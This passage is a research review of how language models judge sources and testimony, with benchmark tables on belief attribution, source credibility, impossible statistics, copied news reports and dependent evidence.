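But models were also especially easy to persuade with commands and with baby talk, such as "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London." A command such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" presupposes that the claim is true, as "knows" does, but baby talk gives no evidence for it. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were persuaded less often. Most of the models had probably already learned the capital of France, so the test mainly measures resistance to falsehoods. The same wording might have a different effect on claims that a model can't check.

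### Choosing an ending in Turkish

Turkish has two common past endings, -DI and -mIş (the capitals stand for letters that change to fit the word). "Ahmet Ali'yi gördü" means that Ahmet saw Ali and, on the traditional account, that the speaker witnessed it. "Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş" means the same, except that the speaker inferred it or heard it from someone. Linguists disagree about whether -DI itself means that the speaker witnessed the event or only suggests it in ordinary contexts.

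In *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, Karakaş and Şimşek (2026) tested whether the choice also depends on how trustworthy a source is. They asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". The speaker has only secondhand information in both cases, so a strict rule about witnessing would require -mIş every time.

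| Source | -DI | -mIş | Other completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More trustworthy | 48.5% | 23.1% | 28.4% |
| Less trustworthy | 36.5% | 33.9% | 29.5% |

The speakers used -DI more often after a trustworthy source, so the ending partly reflects how willing they were to commit to the claim. Its use therefore may not mean that the speaker was there.

The researchers gave 200 such sentences to ten models, ranging from a tiny Turkish version of GPT-2 to Qwen3-32B, using three prompts. The first left the completion open, the second asked for a past tense, and the third offered a choice between the two endings. Gemma 3 27B came closest to the human pattern. When asked for a past tense, it used -DI in 97.9% of its usable answers after trustworthy sources and 84.5% after less trustworthy ones. Other models were inconsistent. With the open prompt, Orbita used -DI more after the less trustworthy sources,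 and several models produced few usable answers or almost always chose the same ending.

In the choice between two endings, no model's shift was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing ten models. They also scored each model on how often it chose -DI for trustworthy sources and -mIş for the rest, and they describe most of the scores, roughly 50% to 58%, as close to chance. But the native speakers' -DI and -mIş answers would score only 58% by this measure, because a trustworthy source makes -DI more likely but not certain. A Turkish version of Gemma 2 9B also scored 58% and shifted by 16 points, the same shift as the speakers' when other completions are left out. With 100 sentences per condition, the test was too small to detect a shift of that size reliably after the correction.

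Most models changed their behavior with the prompt, which is therefore the stronger evidence of a gap. The test also covers only the verb endings that models write, so it doesn't establish whether a model gives a claim less weight when it reads "görmüş" than when it reads "gördü".

### When a model corrects a belief instead of reporting it

A reader of testimony has to judge what the source believes separately from whether that belief is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests this with KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about true and false statements. In one task, a user writes "I believe that" followed by a statement, then asks whether they believe it. The correct answer is always yes, even when the statement is false.

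GPT-4o answered correctly for 98.2% of true statements and 64.4% of false ones, while GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 22.0%. When Suzgun and colleagues extended the test to newer models, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Models also did not reliably grasp that people can know only what is true.

Models released since May 2024 could usually separate a belief from a fact when the believer was someone else, but often failed when it was the user. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they scored 95% on false beliefs in the third person and 62.6% on those in the first person. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), accuracy on third-person beliefs fell by only 1.6% when the belief was false.

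Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, reran the first-person task with 18 wordings on ten open models, including several from the newer Qwen 3.5 family. With "believe", accuracy was still 28 points lower on false statements than on true ones. The gap was 50 points for "vaguely remember" and 49 for "am certain". With "seriously doubt", the models were instead 14 points more accurate on false statements.

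In the five largest models, accuracy stayed at 73% or above, and usually over 90%, at every level of stated confidence from "0% confident" to "80% confident". At "100% confident", accuracy on false statements dropped by 18 to 48 points.

The errors may arise because the models check whether the statement is true, though the question is only about what the user believes. Their written reasoning included this check in about 43% of a sample of answers. On false statements, answers with the check were right 25% of the time, and the others 76%. To test whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction about it to the prompt. The table gives accuracy on false statements.

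| Wording | No instruction | Must check facts | May check facts | Must not check facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

The improvement in the last column is good evidence that the models could report a false belief but were often answering a different question. The question is easy to misread because people seldom ask what they have just said they believe, and a model may reasonably take it as a request to check whether the belief is true. Some answers counted as errors on "vaguely remember" may be correct, since remembering something normally implies that it happened.

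Nguyen and Salim also tried to reduce the checking by changing the models' internal processing so that each answer drew less on the words of the statement. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71% and hardly affected the model's ability to classify the same statements as true or false. It had little or no consistent effect in the other nine models. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models, so the strongest current ones may behave differently.

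A model summarizing a witness's mistaken account may correct the mistake without saying so. Readers of the summary would then think the witness had been right, and might trust the witness's other claims too much.

### Three kinds of unreliable narrator

Literary scholars call a narrator unreliable when readers have reason to doubt the narrator's version of events. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (Brei, Henry and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in TUNA, a dataset of 817 short first-person texts made up of 499 fiction excerpts, 106 blog posts, 112 Reddit posts and 100 hotel reviews. The dataset covers narrators who mislead unintentionally and excludes deliberate liars.

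Annotators who had studied English literature labeled each text for three kinds of unreliability:

- Intra-narrational unreliability depends on verbal tics, such as "I think", "it's hard to remember", a defensive tone or a digression. One narrator in the dataset admits to having been drunk at the time.
- Inter-narrational unreliability involves a second point of view. For example, a narrator is about to accept a wonderful offer when a judge calls the people behind it scammers. This category also includes narrators who describe their own unreliable past and don't seem to have changed.
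- Inter-textual unreliability means that the narrator resembles a familiar character type. The types are the naïf, who misses what is going on, the madman, the pícaro (a cunning rogue) and the clown, who presents events in a new light.

At least two annotators read each text. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.75, 0.71 and 0.73 for the three kinds, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then discussed their differences and settled on one label.

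Brei and colleagues scored models by macro-F1. For each label, this measure combines how often the model was right when it used the label with what share of the texts with that label it found. It averages the results over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

| Kind of unreliability | Number of labels | Random guessing, at most | o3-mini, no examples | Best model and method |
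|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal tics | 2 | 50% | 42% | 64% |
| Second point of view | 3 | 33% | 32% | 36% |
| Character type | 5 | 20% | 17% | 31% |

The researchers conclude that verbal tics are easiest for models to identify and character types hardest, because identifying a type requires more abstract inferences. But the number of labels also rises from two to five, which would lower the scores even if the inferences were equally hard. The best result beats random guessing by 14 points for verbal tics, 11 for character types and only about 3 for a second point of view. The models' clearest weakness is therefore noticing when another person's account undermines the narrator's.

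Training on fiction sometimes helped with other texts. After training on the fiction excerpts in order from easier to harder, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67% on verbal tics in hotel reviews, compared with 58% without any examples. It scored about 13% on character types in Reddit posts either way.

### Verbal tics and limited views

A verbal tic is part of how someone writes, whereas a limited view depends on where that person was. The two often occur together, but an account can have either, both or neither, as in these accounts of the ferry.

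| | Watched from the dock | Was at home |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds sure | "The ferry left at ten to nine." | "The ferry left at ten to nine." |
| Sounds unsure | "I think it left at ten to nine, or thereabouts." | "I was at home, but apparently it left at ten to nine." |

Weighing the testimony requires separating the left column from the right, but a model that detected tics perfectly would only separate the bottom row from the top. The sentences in the top row are identical, so a reader can tell them apart only by using other information, such as a remark three paragraphs earlier about cooking breakfast. TUNA's annotators treated narrators as reliable unless the text gave a reason for doubt. A narrator who confidently describes a meeting behind a closed door could therefore pass as reliable, unless another voice objects or the narrator fits one of the four types.

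A source who admits to not having seen something is more useful than one who guesses, so treating verbal tics as faults can lead to the opposite of the right conclusion. "I don't remember what he was wearing" should lower a reader's confidence in any description of the clothes, but may raise it for the rest of the account. TUNA gives each text a single label for verbal tics, so it can't record both effects.

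The other experiments have a related limitation, in that none of them separates a model that reasons about what a source could have seen from one that has learned which phrases tend to accompany errors. Jhang's "someone" had no stated vantage point, and the Turkish sentences varied the source's trustworthiness without describing what the source had seen. A test could use all four kinds of account in the table, place the evidence about the witness's whereabouts far from the claim, and measure how much each account changes the model's estimate. Models that can work out what a character in a story could see might do well on it, but they would have to apply that ability without being asked about the character.

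### Hedged answers that favor one reading

A model's own hedges can also be a poor guide to how much it has left open. For *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 prompts about ambiguous social situations and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025. In one prompt, a woman laughed at everything the user said all evening, then left without mentioning another meeting. Others involved a supervisor who had turned cold and a friend who hadn't repaid a debt.

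Only 9 of the 72 answers kept the ambiguity open. In 63, the model used words such as "maybe" or "it seems" but organized the answer around one interpretation. The model also gave advice in 63 answers that made sense only if a particular reading was right. For example, Gemini wrote "I'd lean more toward" one explanation of the debt, then recommended a gentle conversation on that basis.

Half of the prompts described the situation in the first person and half in the third. Models developed the narrator's suspicion into a fuller story in 36% of first-person answers and 19% of third-person ones. They replaced it with a different explanation, stated just as confidently, in 8% and 17% respectively. The difference was largest for students puzzled by a teacher, where models built on the student's suspicion in four of nine first-person answers and none of nine third-person ones. The narrator couldn't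 see the other person's intentions in either version, so models had no more reason to trust the suspicion when it was in the first person.

These numbers are less certain than they look. One author coded all the answers, and the paper reports no check that another reader would have coded them the same way. The standard was also strict, since a single piece of advice that assumed a particular reading disqualified an answer. A model isn't wrong to favor an interpretation if the evidence supports it. Someone who thinks a friend has probably forgotten a debt can reasonably suggest mentioning it, while allowing that the friend may be avoiding the subject.

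Nobody recorded what the other people really meant, so the study can't show which leanings were justified. Researchers could test this with situations whose explanation later became known. They could ask models for a probability along with their advice, then check whether readings given a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time.

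## How models choose between conflicting sources

A model that searches the web will often find two accounts that can't both be right. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. A document in the prompt can contradict either the model's parametric knowledge, which it learned in training, or another document in the prompt. If a model rejects a document that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the cause may be low trust in the source or the model's parametric knowledge. Two conflicting documents about a fictional town avoid this ambiguity, because the model has only the documents and their sources to go on.

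### A ranking of invented sources

Schuster and colleagues created conflicts between sources by writing rival descriptions of 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities. The descriptions in each pair differed in one detail, such as a birth date or the location of a headquarters. After removing implausible versions, they had 7,440 conflicting pairs. Each prompt contained the two versions as tables and a question about the detail, with the two values as possible answers.

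A table could name its source, which was also invented. Some sources were government agencies, such as the civil registry of a fictional town. Others were newspapers, private individuals such as Natalie Kennedy, or social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505. The researchers tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

They measured how much a model's answer changed when the prompt named the sources. If source x supports answer A and source y supports answer B, then

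preference for x over y = P(A | sources named) − P(A | sources not named)

Suppose a registry and a social media user give different birth years for the same person in separate tables, and the model tends to favor whichever table comes first. When the sources aren't named, the model gives the registry's year a probability of 60% if the registry's table is first and 44% if it is second. Naming the sources raises these probabilities to 78% and 58%, increases of 18 and 14 points. The average increase is 16 points, which is the model's preference for the registry with most of the effect of position removed.

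This measure has no correct value, because nobody knows how accurate an invented registry is. But a shift from 60% to 78% multiplies the odds by about 2.4, which would be reasonable for a reader who expected the registry to be right 90% of the time and the user 79%.

All 13 models preferred a table with any named source to one marked "No source available". Eleven preferred both kinds of institution (government and newspapers) to both kinds of individual (people and social media users). In the models' combined ranking, government came first, newspapers second, and both kinds of individual last.

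Some of the models' preference for government sources may be a sensible use of vantage point. A government label doesn't establish that anyone at the agency saw the event, but the researchers matched agencies to subjects in this test, and a civil registry is well placed to know a birth date. Prestige also seems to matter. All the models favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, although neither number indicates what the source could observe. Most models only slightly favored a newspaper from the same place as the entity, even though a local paper would usually have the better view.

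Personal traits had similarly weak effects. Most models slightly favored women, older people and people with academic titles. Some studies of human readers have instead found a preference for men.

### Stated and actual preferences

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible, without giving them any conflicting facts. They compared the answers with the models' behavior for 15 pairs of source types in each of the 13 models. In 139 of the 195 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behavior but significantly stronger. In 38 cases, a significant preference reversed between the two. A model's stated preference is therefore an unreliable predictor of which source's facts it will repeat.

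The models also seldom declined to choose. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of no more than 20%, whether or not the prompt named sources. Adding the option didn't change how 11 of the models ranked the sources.

### Track records without prestige

A source's record of past accuracy is much better evidence of its reliability than its title. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether models use such records. Two sources with no prestige disagreed about something, such as where an object was. One had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and left everything else unchanged.

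A reader with no other information should side with the source that has the better record, and so should switch sources when the records are swapped. The table shows how many percentage points the share of choices moved. For comparison, the last column gives the size of the change when only the order of the text changed.

| Model | Identified the better record | Shift after swapping records | Shift after changing text order |
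|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 0.7 | 43.7 |

All seven models could identify the more accurate source, but they differed widely in whether they followed it. Qwen3.5-27B responded far more to the order of the text than to the records.

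The failure doesn't seem to be permanent. When the researchers restated the facts about each source at the end of the prompt, the effect of swapping records rose from 1 point to 26 in Qwen3.5-27B. Arranging those facts in a ledger made little further difference, but adding a rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect to 64 points. Qwen3.6-27B showed a similar pattern. In a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout.

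No experiment here gives a government agency a poor track record and a social media user a good one. That would be the most direct test of whether a model that can use track records will do so when they conflict with prestige. An older study, *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o reported more confidence when evidence for an answer came from a reputable source than when it came from an anonymous post, but their accuracy didn't always improve.

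### A model's own knowledge, a user and a document

A model may know something about the question, have a document that supports one answer, and be talking with a user who believes another. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on this three-way conflict, using multiple-choice questions on common sense and arithmetic. The prompt could attribute a right or wrong answer to the user, to a document, or to both, in closely matched wording.

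Across the two tests, there were 54 combinations of model and test. In 39 of them, the document had more influence than the user. Post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, strengthened this preference. In the Llama family, a correct claim from the user had 1.19 times the effect of one from a document before post-training and 0.85 times afterward. (The effect here is the factor by which the claim raised the odds of a right answer.)

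The word "document" gives no information about who wrote the claim or how they knew it, so this is another preference for a type of source. The preference nearly disappeared when the researchers replaced bare answers with longer claims that fitted the question's context, with the average ratio rising from about 0.85 to between 0.97 and 0.99.

The models were also much better at accepting corrections than at resisting errors. When a model answered wrongly on its own, a correct claim led it to the right answer 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the test and source. When it answered correctly on its own, it kept its answer against a wrong claim only 31% to 41% of the time.

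Li and colleagues estimate that a model's own knowledge accounted for 44% of the total influence on average, which is probably too high. They measure the influence of the model's knowledge by comparing being right with being wrong, but they measure the influence of the user and the document by comparing a correct claim with no claim. The comparison between user and document doesn't have this problem.

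The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on examples with every combination of right, wrong and missing claims. Qwen3-8B's accuracy against wrong claims rose from 11% to 52%. Some of this gain came from resisting outside claims in general, since the model also accepted fewer corrections (65%, down from 92%). But its accuracy when the user and document disagreed rose from 60% to 74%, so the training improved its judgment overall.

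### Methods that sound right and numbers that can't be

A source can also seem reliable because of how it describes its methods. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), a model reads a workplace chat in which four sources, including an analyst, estimate a figure such as the share of customers a company keeps. The researchers varied whether the analyst gave a bare number, described a suitable method, added statistics, or used technical jargon unrelated to the problem.

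Some of the statistics were impossible. In one version, the analyst surveyed 2,400 customers, found that 75% had stayed, and gave a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size would normally give an interval about 3.5 percentage points wide, nearly 60 times as wide as the analyst's. An interval that narrow would require surveying about eight million customers.

The researchers measured reliance on the analyst as follows:

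reliance = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

If the other sources average 82%, the analyst says 49%, and a model answers 60%, the model has moved 22 of the 33 points toward the analyst, a reliance of 0.67. When the analyst disagreed with all the other sources, Claude Opus 4.5's reliance averaged 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. Irrelevant jargon had hardly any effect, so models did distinguish a suitable method from an unsuitable one. Across six models, adding impossible statistics to a description of the method increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

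This could happen because the models can't recognize the flaw. To check, Pradhan and Goley gave them the analyst's claim alone and asked for a statistical review. The models criticized every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw. The next table shows these results for Opus 4.5, along with the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence in the chat.

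| Scenario | Identified the flaw in isolation | Influence: method only | Influence: valid statistics | Influence: impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Marketing | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Public health | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

The models did better on retention than you would expect from the pooled figures. Opus correctly gave the impossible interval no more weight than no statistics at all, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did much the same. In marketing, the models could seldom identify the flaw even in isolation, so they had little ability to apply when weighing the sources. Public health gives the clearest evidence that Opus had an ability it didn't use. Opus nearly always recognized that the reported correlation was too high, yet it gave the analyst more influence for reporting that correlation than for reporting a valid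 one.

Models often relied on the analyst even after noticing a problem in the chat. In the retention scenario, five models questioned the impossible interval in their written reasoning in 12% to 29% of cases, then endorsed the analyst in about half to three quarters of those cases.

When told to check the statistics, most models relied less on valid ones as well as impossible ones. The researchers also tried a checklist that named the exact errors to look for. They conclude that it made the models more skeptical in general but no better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones, but their figures support a more favorable reading.

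| Model | Valid | Impossible | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

With the checklist, the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, and GPT-5.4's trust in the valid ones barely fell. The checklist isn't a practical fix, because a real user wouldn't know which errors to list, but it shows that a prompt can get models to use some of their ability to tell the two apart.

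### What the activations encode about a source's methods

Pradhan and Goley then trained probes on two open 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen and OLMo. One probe was meant to distinguish suitable methods from irrelevant jargon, and the other to distinguish valid from impossible statistics. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so that it couldn't rely on the vocabulary of a single subject. The probe for methods had an AUROC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. The probe for statistics scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance.

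When the models read only the analyst's claim, the probe for statistics appeared to do much better, scoring 0.87 and 0.88. But the researchers counted a probe that ranked every example backward as a perfect success, and a probe trained on public health ranked every retention example backward. The activations for a lone claim therefore contain some information about impossible statistics, but the models don't seem to have one general representation of whether numbers are valid.

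The researchers ran causal tests to find which parts of the prompt controlled the estimate. They added noise to the model's representation of the analyst's description, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see where the original answer returned. When the analyst disagreed with everyone, restoring the description in early layers had a large effect. Valid and impossible statistics produced nearly the same pattern. When most of the other sources agreed with the analyst, the description hardly mattered.

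These tests skipped the model's written reasoning, so they apply only to what the model represents before it starts to reason, which is just part of how a reasoning model reaches an answer. However, the same behavior appeared with reasoning on and off.

### Sources the model should ignore

In *The SMeL Test* (SMeL stands for Synthetic Media Literacy), Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) explicitly told models to disregard untrustworthy sources. They had GPT-4o write about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, and labeled each text with a matching web address.

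In one task, only a bad source answered the question, and the model was supposed to reply "I don't know". In another, a good source and a bad one gave different answers. In the last, the model had to write a summary without using anything from the bad source. The table gives the error rates when the bad source was fan fiction and the good one was Britannica.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
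|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fan fiction has an answer | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Fan fiction contradicts Britannica | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Summary with both available | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose Britannica over fan fiction, but it also nearly always repeated fan fiction when it had no other source. The prompt had told it to abstain unless it had a clearly trustworthy source, so repeating fan fiction broke that instruction even if the detail happened to be accurate. The model could rank the two sources, but it did not apply a minimum standard of trustworthiness. This matters for testimony because a badly placed witness is often the only one.

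The models could identify the better sources when asked, and those that reasoned before answering usually did better when sources conflicted. But even with reasoning, they didn't always follow their own judgments. While planning one summary, Gemini described a fan fiction text as creative writing that needed corroboration. It then wrote that the agency might run a "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which only the fan fiction mentioned. These models are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

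Ahdritz and Kleiman also paired real Reuters articles with articles from unreliable websites and inserted conflicting details, such as the color of someone's shirt. Gemini failed to give Reuters' answer 24% of the time and answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, so almost all of these failures seem to have been refusals to choose. Its explanation for one refusal described Reuters as more trustworthy. The test counts "I don't know" as an error, but it is a defensible answer about a shirt. Reuters' general reliability is some reason to favor its version, but doesn't establish that its reporter saw the person.

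### When repetition beats credibility

To measure the effect of repetition within a prompt, Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting information from a government agency and social media users, then strengthened the users' side in different ways. The table shows how far each change moved the models' average preference.

| Change to the prompt | Adds a source? | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
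| A second user gets a copy of the table | Yes | 33.9 |
| A second user's name goes above the existing table | Yes | 6.2 |
| The first user's table appears twice | No | 30.0 |

The first two changes convey the same information, so a careful reader would respond equally to both. The models responded mainly to the third, a second copy of the table, which reversed their preference for the government agency even though it added no evidence. Telling them that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

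Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to answer prompts with a repeated table as the original model did when the table appeared only once. They used newspapers and private individuals in training, then tested the model on government agencies and social media users. They also added an instruction to consider credibility. When a table from a government source conflicted with an unattributed one, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training examples repeated tables but never added a second independent source, so the model may have learned to disregard repeated text without learning to count independent sources.

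### Copies from different newspapers

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 sampled English-language articles had near-copies from other outlets. They then showed models false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. The models had no way to know, and they accepted true claims at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the acceptance rates measure how easily each kind of report persuades a model.

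| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| The same, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three outlets, different wording | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
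| Three copies from Reuters, AP and BBC News | 69% | 55% | 100% | 50% |

The models should have counted the three reports as one after being told that they shared a source, but none did. The two smaller models ignored the note about the shared source. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim that came with the note, including the true ones, although it had accepted 64% of the false claims based on a single report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim.

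Claims from famous news outlets were no more persuasive than claims from invented ones. Phi4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted identical copies less often when they came from famous agencies, perhaps because rival agencies would not normally publish the same text. This is compatible with the ranking of invented sources, because that ranking compared institutions with individuals, while every source here was a news outlet.

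Removing copies before the model sees them is more dependable than telling the model about them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and used software to keep one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from at least 57% to 9%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. The software also recognized most articles that a language model had reworded, but it caught only 17% of pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add their own names and figures.

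Some newer models distinguish shared from separate evidence when the prompt describes where each report came from. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B's choices moved by 2 points when a report was repeated, 6 points when a second speaker relayed it, and 59 points when the second speaker had separate evidence. GPT-5.4's choices shifted by 75 points when the second speaker's evidence was separate instead of shared, even though the model largely ignored the sources' track records.

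### Comparing models with exact answers

Related reports are often only partly independent. Three journalists might interview the same official and each make their own mistakes, so a second article adds some evidence, but less than a second official would. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built puzzles in which the right discount for this overlap can be calculated.

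Each puzzle has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources, with three reports from each. A single report is right 65% of the time, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. The dependence, δ, is the correlation between the correctness of any two reports from the same source. When δ is 0, the reports err independently, and when it is 1, they are always the same. The prompt includes all these numbers.

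Three agreeing reports from one source count as w independent reports, so they multiply the odds by 1.86 to the power w. The table gives the correct w, the belief it produces when starting from 50%, and the w that best fits Claude Haiku 5.5's answers.

| Dependence (δ) | Correct weight (w) | Correct belief | Haiku 5.5's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 2.64 |
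| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% | 2.91 |

Haiku gave too much weight to agreement at every level, and treated three identical reports almost as if they were independent. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse on identical reports, with weights of 3.4 and 5.5. GPT-6 Luna, a small model running without reasoning, instead stayed too close to the starting probability. All but 3 of the 5,952 puzzle answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the correct probability.

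A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues found that this made Opus and Sol worse whenever the reports were not identical, because both followed the instruction and discarded useful evidence. With independent reports, it added 0.044 to their average squared error, compared with an unavoidable error of 0.133 from not knowing the hidden fact. The instruction also hurt Haiku with independent reports but helped it with identical ones. Telling the models instead that copies add nothing but separate reports from one source may add something did almost no harm to any of the four newer models.

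These puzzles leave out most of the difficulty of weighing real testimony because the prompt gives the exact accuracy and dependence of the reports. In a follow-up, the researchers described the dependence in words instead of giving numbers. Opus then matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 puzzles and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when they had the numbers. Neither model could be expected to infer the missing numbers, but both gave less weight to agreement when the reports were more dependent. The prompt still identified which reports shared a source, which news readers often have to work out from the text.

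## How models judge a speaker's expertise and motives

In Shao and colleagues' puzzles, the prompt gave the accuracy of each report. A reader of real testimony has to estimate accuracy from what they know about the speaker, whose track record is often in a different subject and who may gain from being believed.

### How far a good record reaches

If a forecaster is right about the river 90% of the time, their next river forecast has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the same forecaster names the cause of a fever, the listener must also judge whether the skill carries over. Suppose there is an even chance that it does, and that otherwise the forecaster is guessing between two causes. The chance of a right answer is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%, so the ratio falls to 2.3, and it would fall to 1 if the skill did not carry over at all.

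Guan measured how far models apply such a record to different claims, using the two river forecasters who were right in 18 and 10 of 20 weeks. The models rated how likely each claim was to be true, from 0 to 100, with either the better or the worse forecaster endorsing it. The table shows how many points higher the rating was with the better forecaster.

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Religious claims about the real world |
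|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −2.1 |

Guan emphasizes the drop between natural and spiritual causes, but the natural causes deserve as much attention. They include goat pens as the source of a fever and market seed as the source of an orchard blight. A log of river levels doesn't show that a forecaster knows about either, yet GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave the record about as much weight on these claims as on claims about the river. Llama, the exception in Guan's account, may have drawn the most defensible line. The river record also influenced DeepSeek's ratings of claims about God and the afterlife, although that result comes from only one response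 per prompt.

The small effect on spiritual causes could have been an artifact of the scale. Without an endorsement, the models rated these claims between 0 and 7. A likelihood ratio of 2 raises a 50% claim to 67%, but it raises a 5% claim only to about 10%. Guan therefore compared the ratings as log-odds, and endorsements still had a larger effect on claims about natural causes in all six models.

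In a second check, the models were told that they had always lived in this village and that everyone there knew spirits existed. This raised the starting ratings for spiritual causes to between 26 and 63. In Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, the better record still added 25 to 27 points to ratings for natural causes and only 5 to 9 to those for spiritual ones. The gap was smaller in DeepSeek and disappeared in Qwen, so Qwen's earlier result probably did come from its low starting point. However, the models may have been playing a villager instead of reasoning about a world with spirits in it.

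### What a source says about its method

Guan also varied how the better forecaster explained his success. In one version he read a marked post in the water every morning, and in another a river spirit showed him what would happen. His twenty-week record was the same in both, but crediting the spirit reduced the record's effect on ratings of claims about natural causes by 5 to 18 points in every model. The effect fell from 22.9 to 7.9 points in Sonnet and from 11.5 to −4.7 in GPT-5, so GPT-5 rated a claim slightly lower when the accurate forecaster endorsed it than when the inaccurate one did.

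Some discount is reasonable, since someone who credits a spirit may reason badly about fevers even if the log already shows how well the method works for the river. When the forecaster instead credited an "intuitive sense" of the water, Haiku and Qwen reduced their trust at least as much as they had for the spirit, which suggests that they discount any method nobody can check. Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek reduced their trust more for the spirit than for the intuitive sense.

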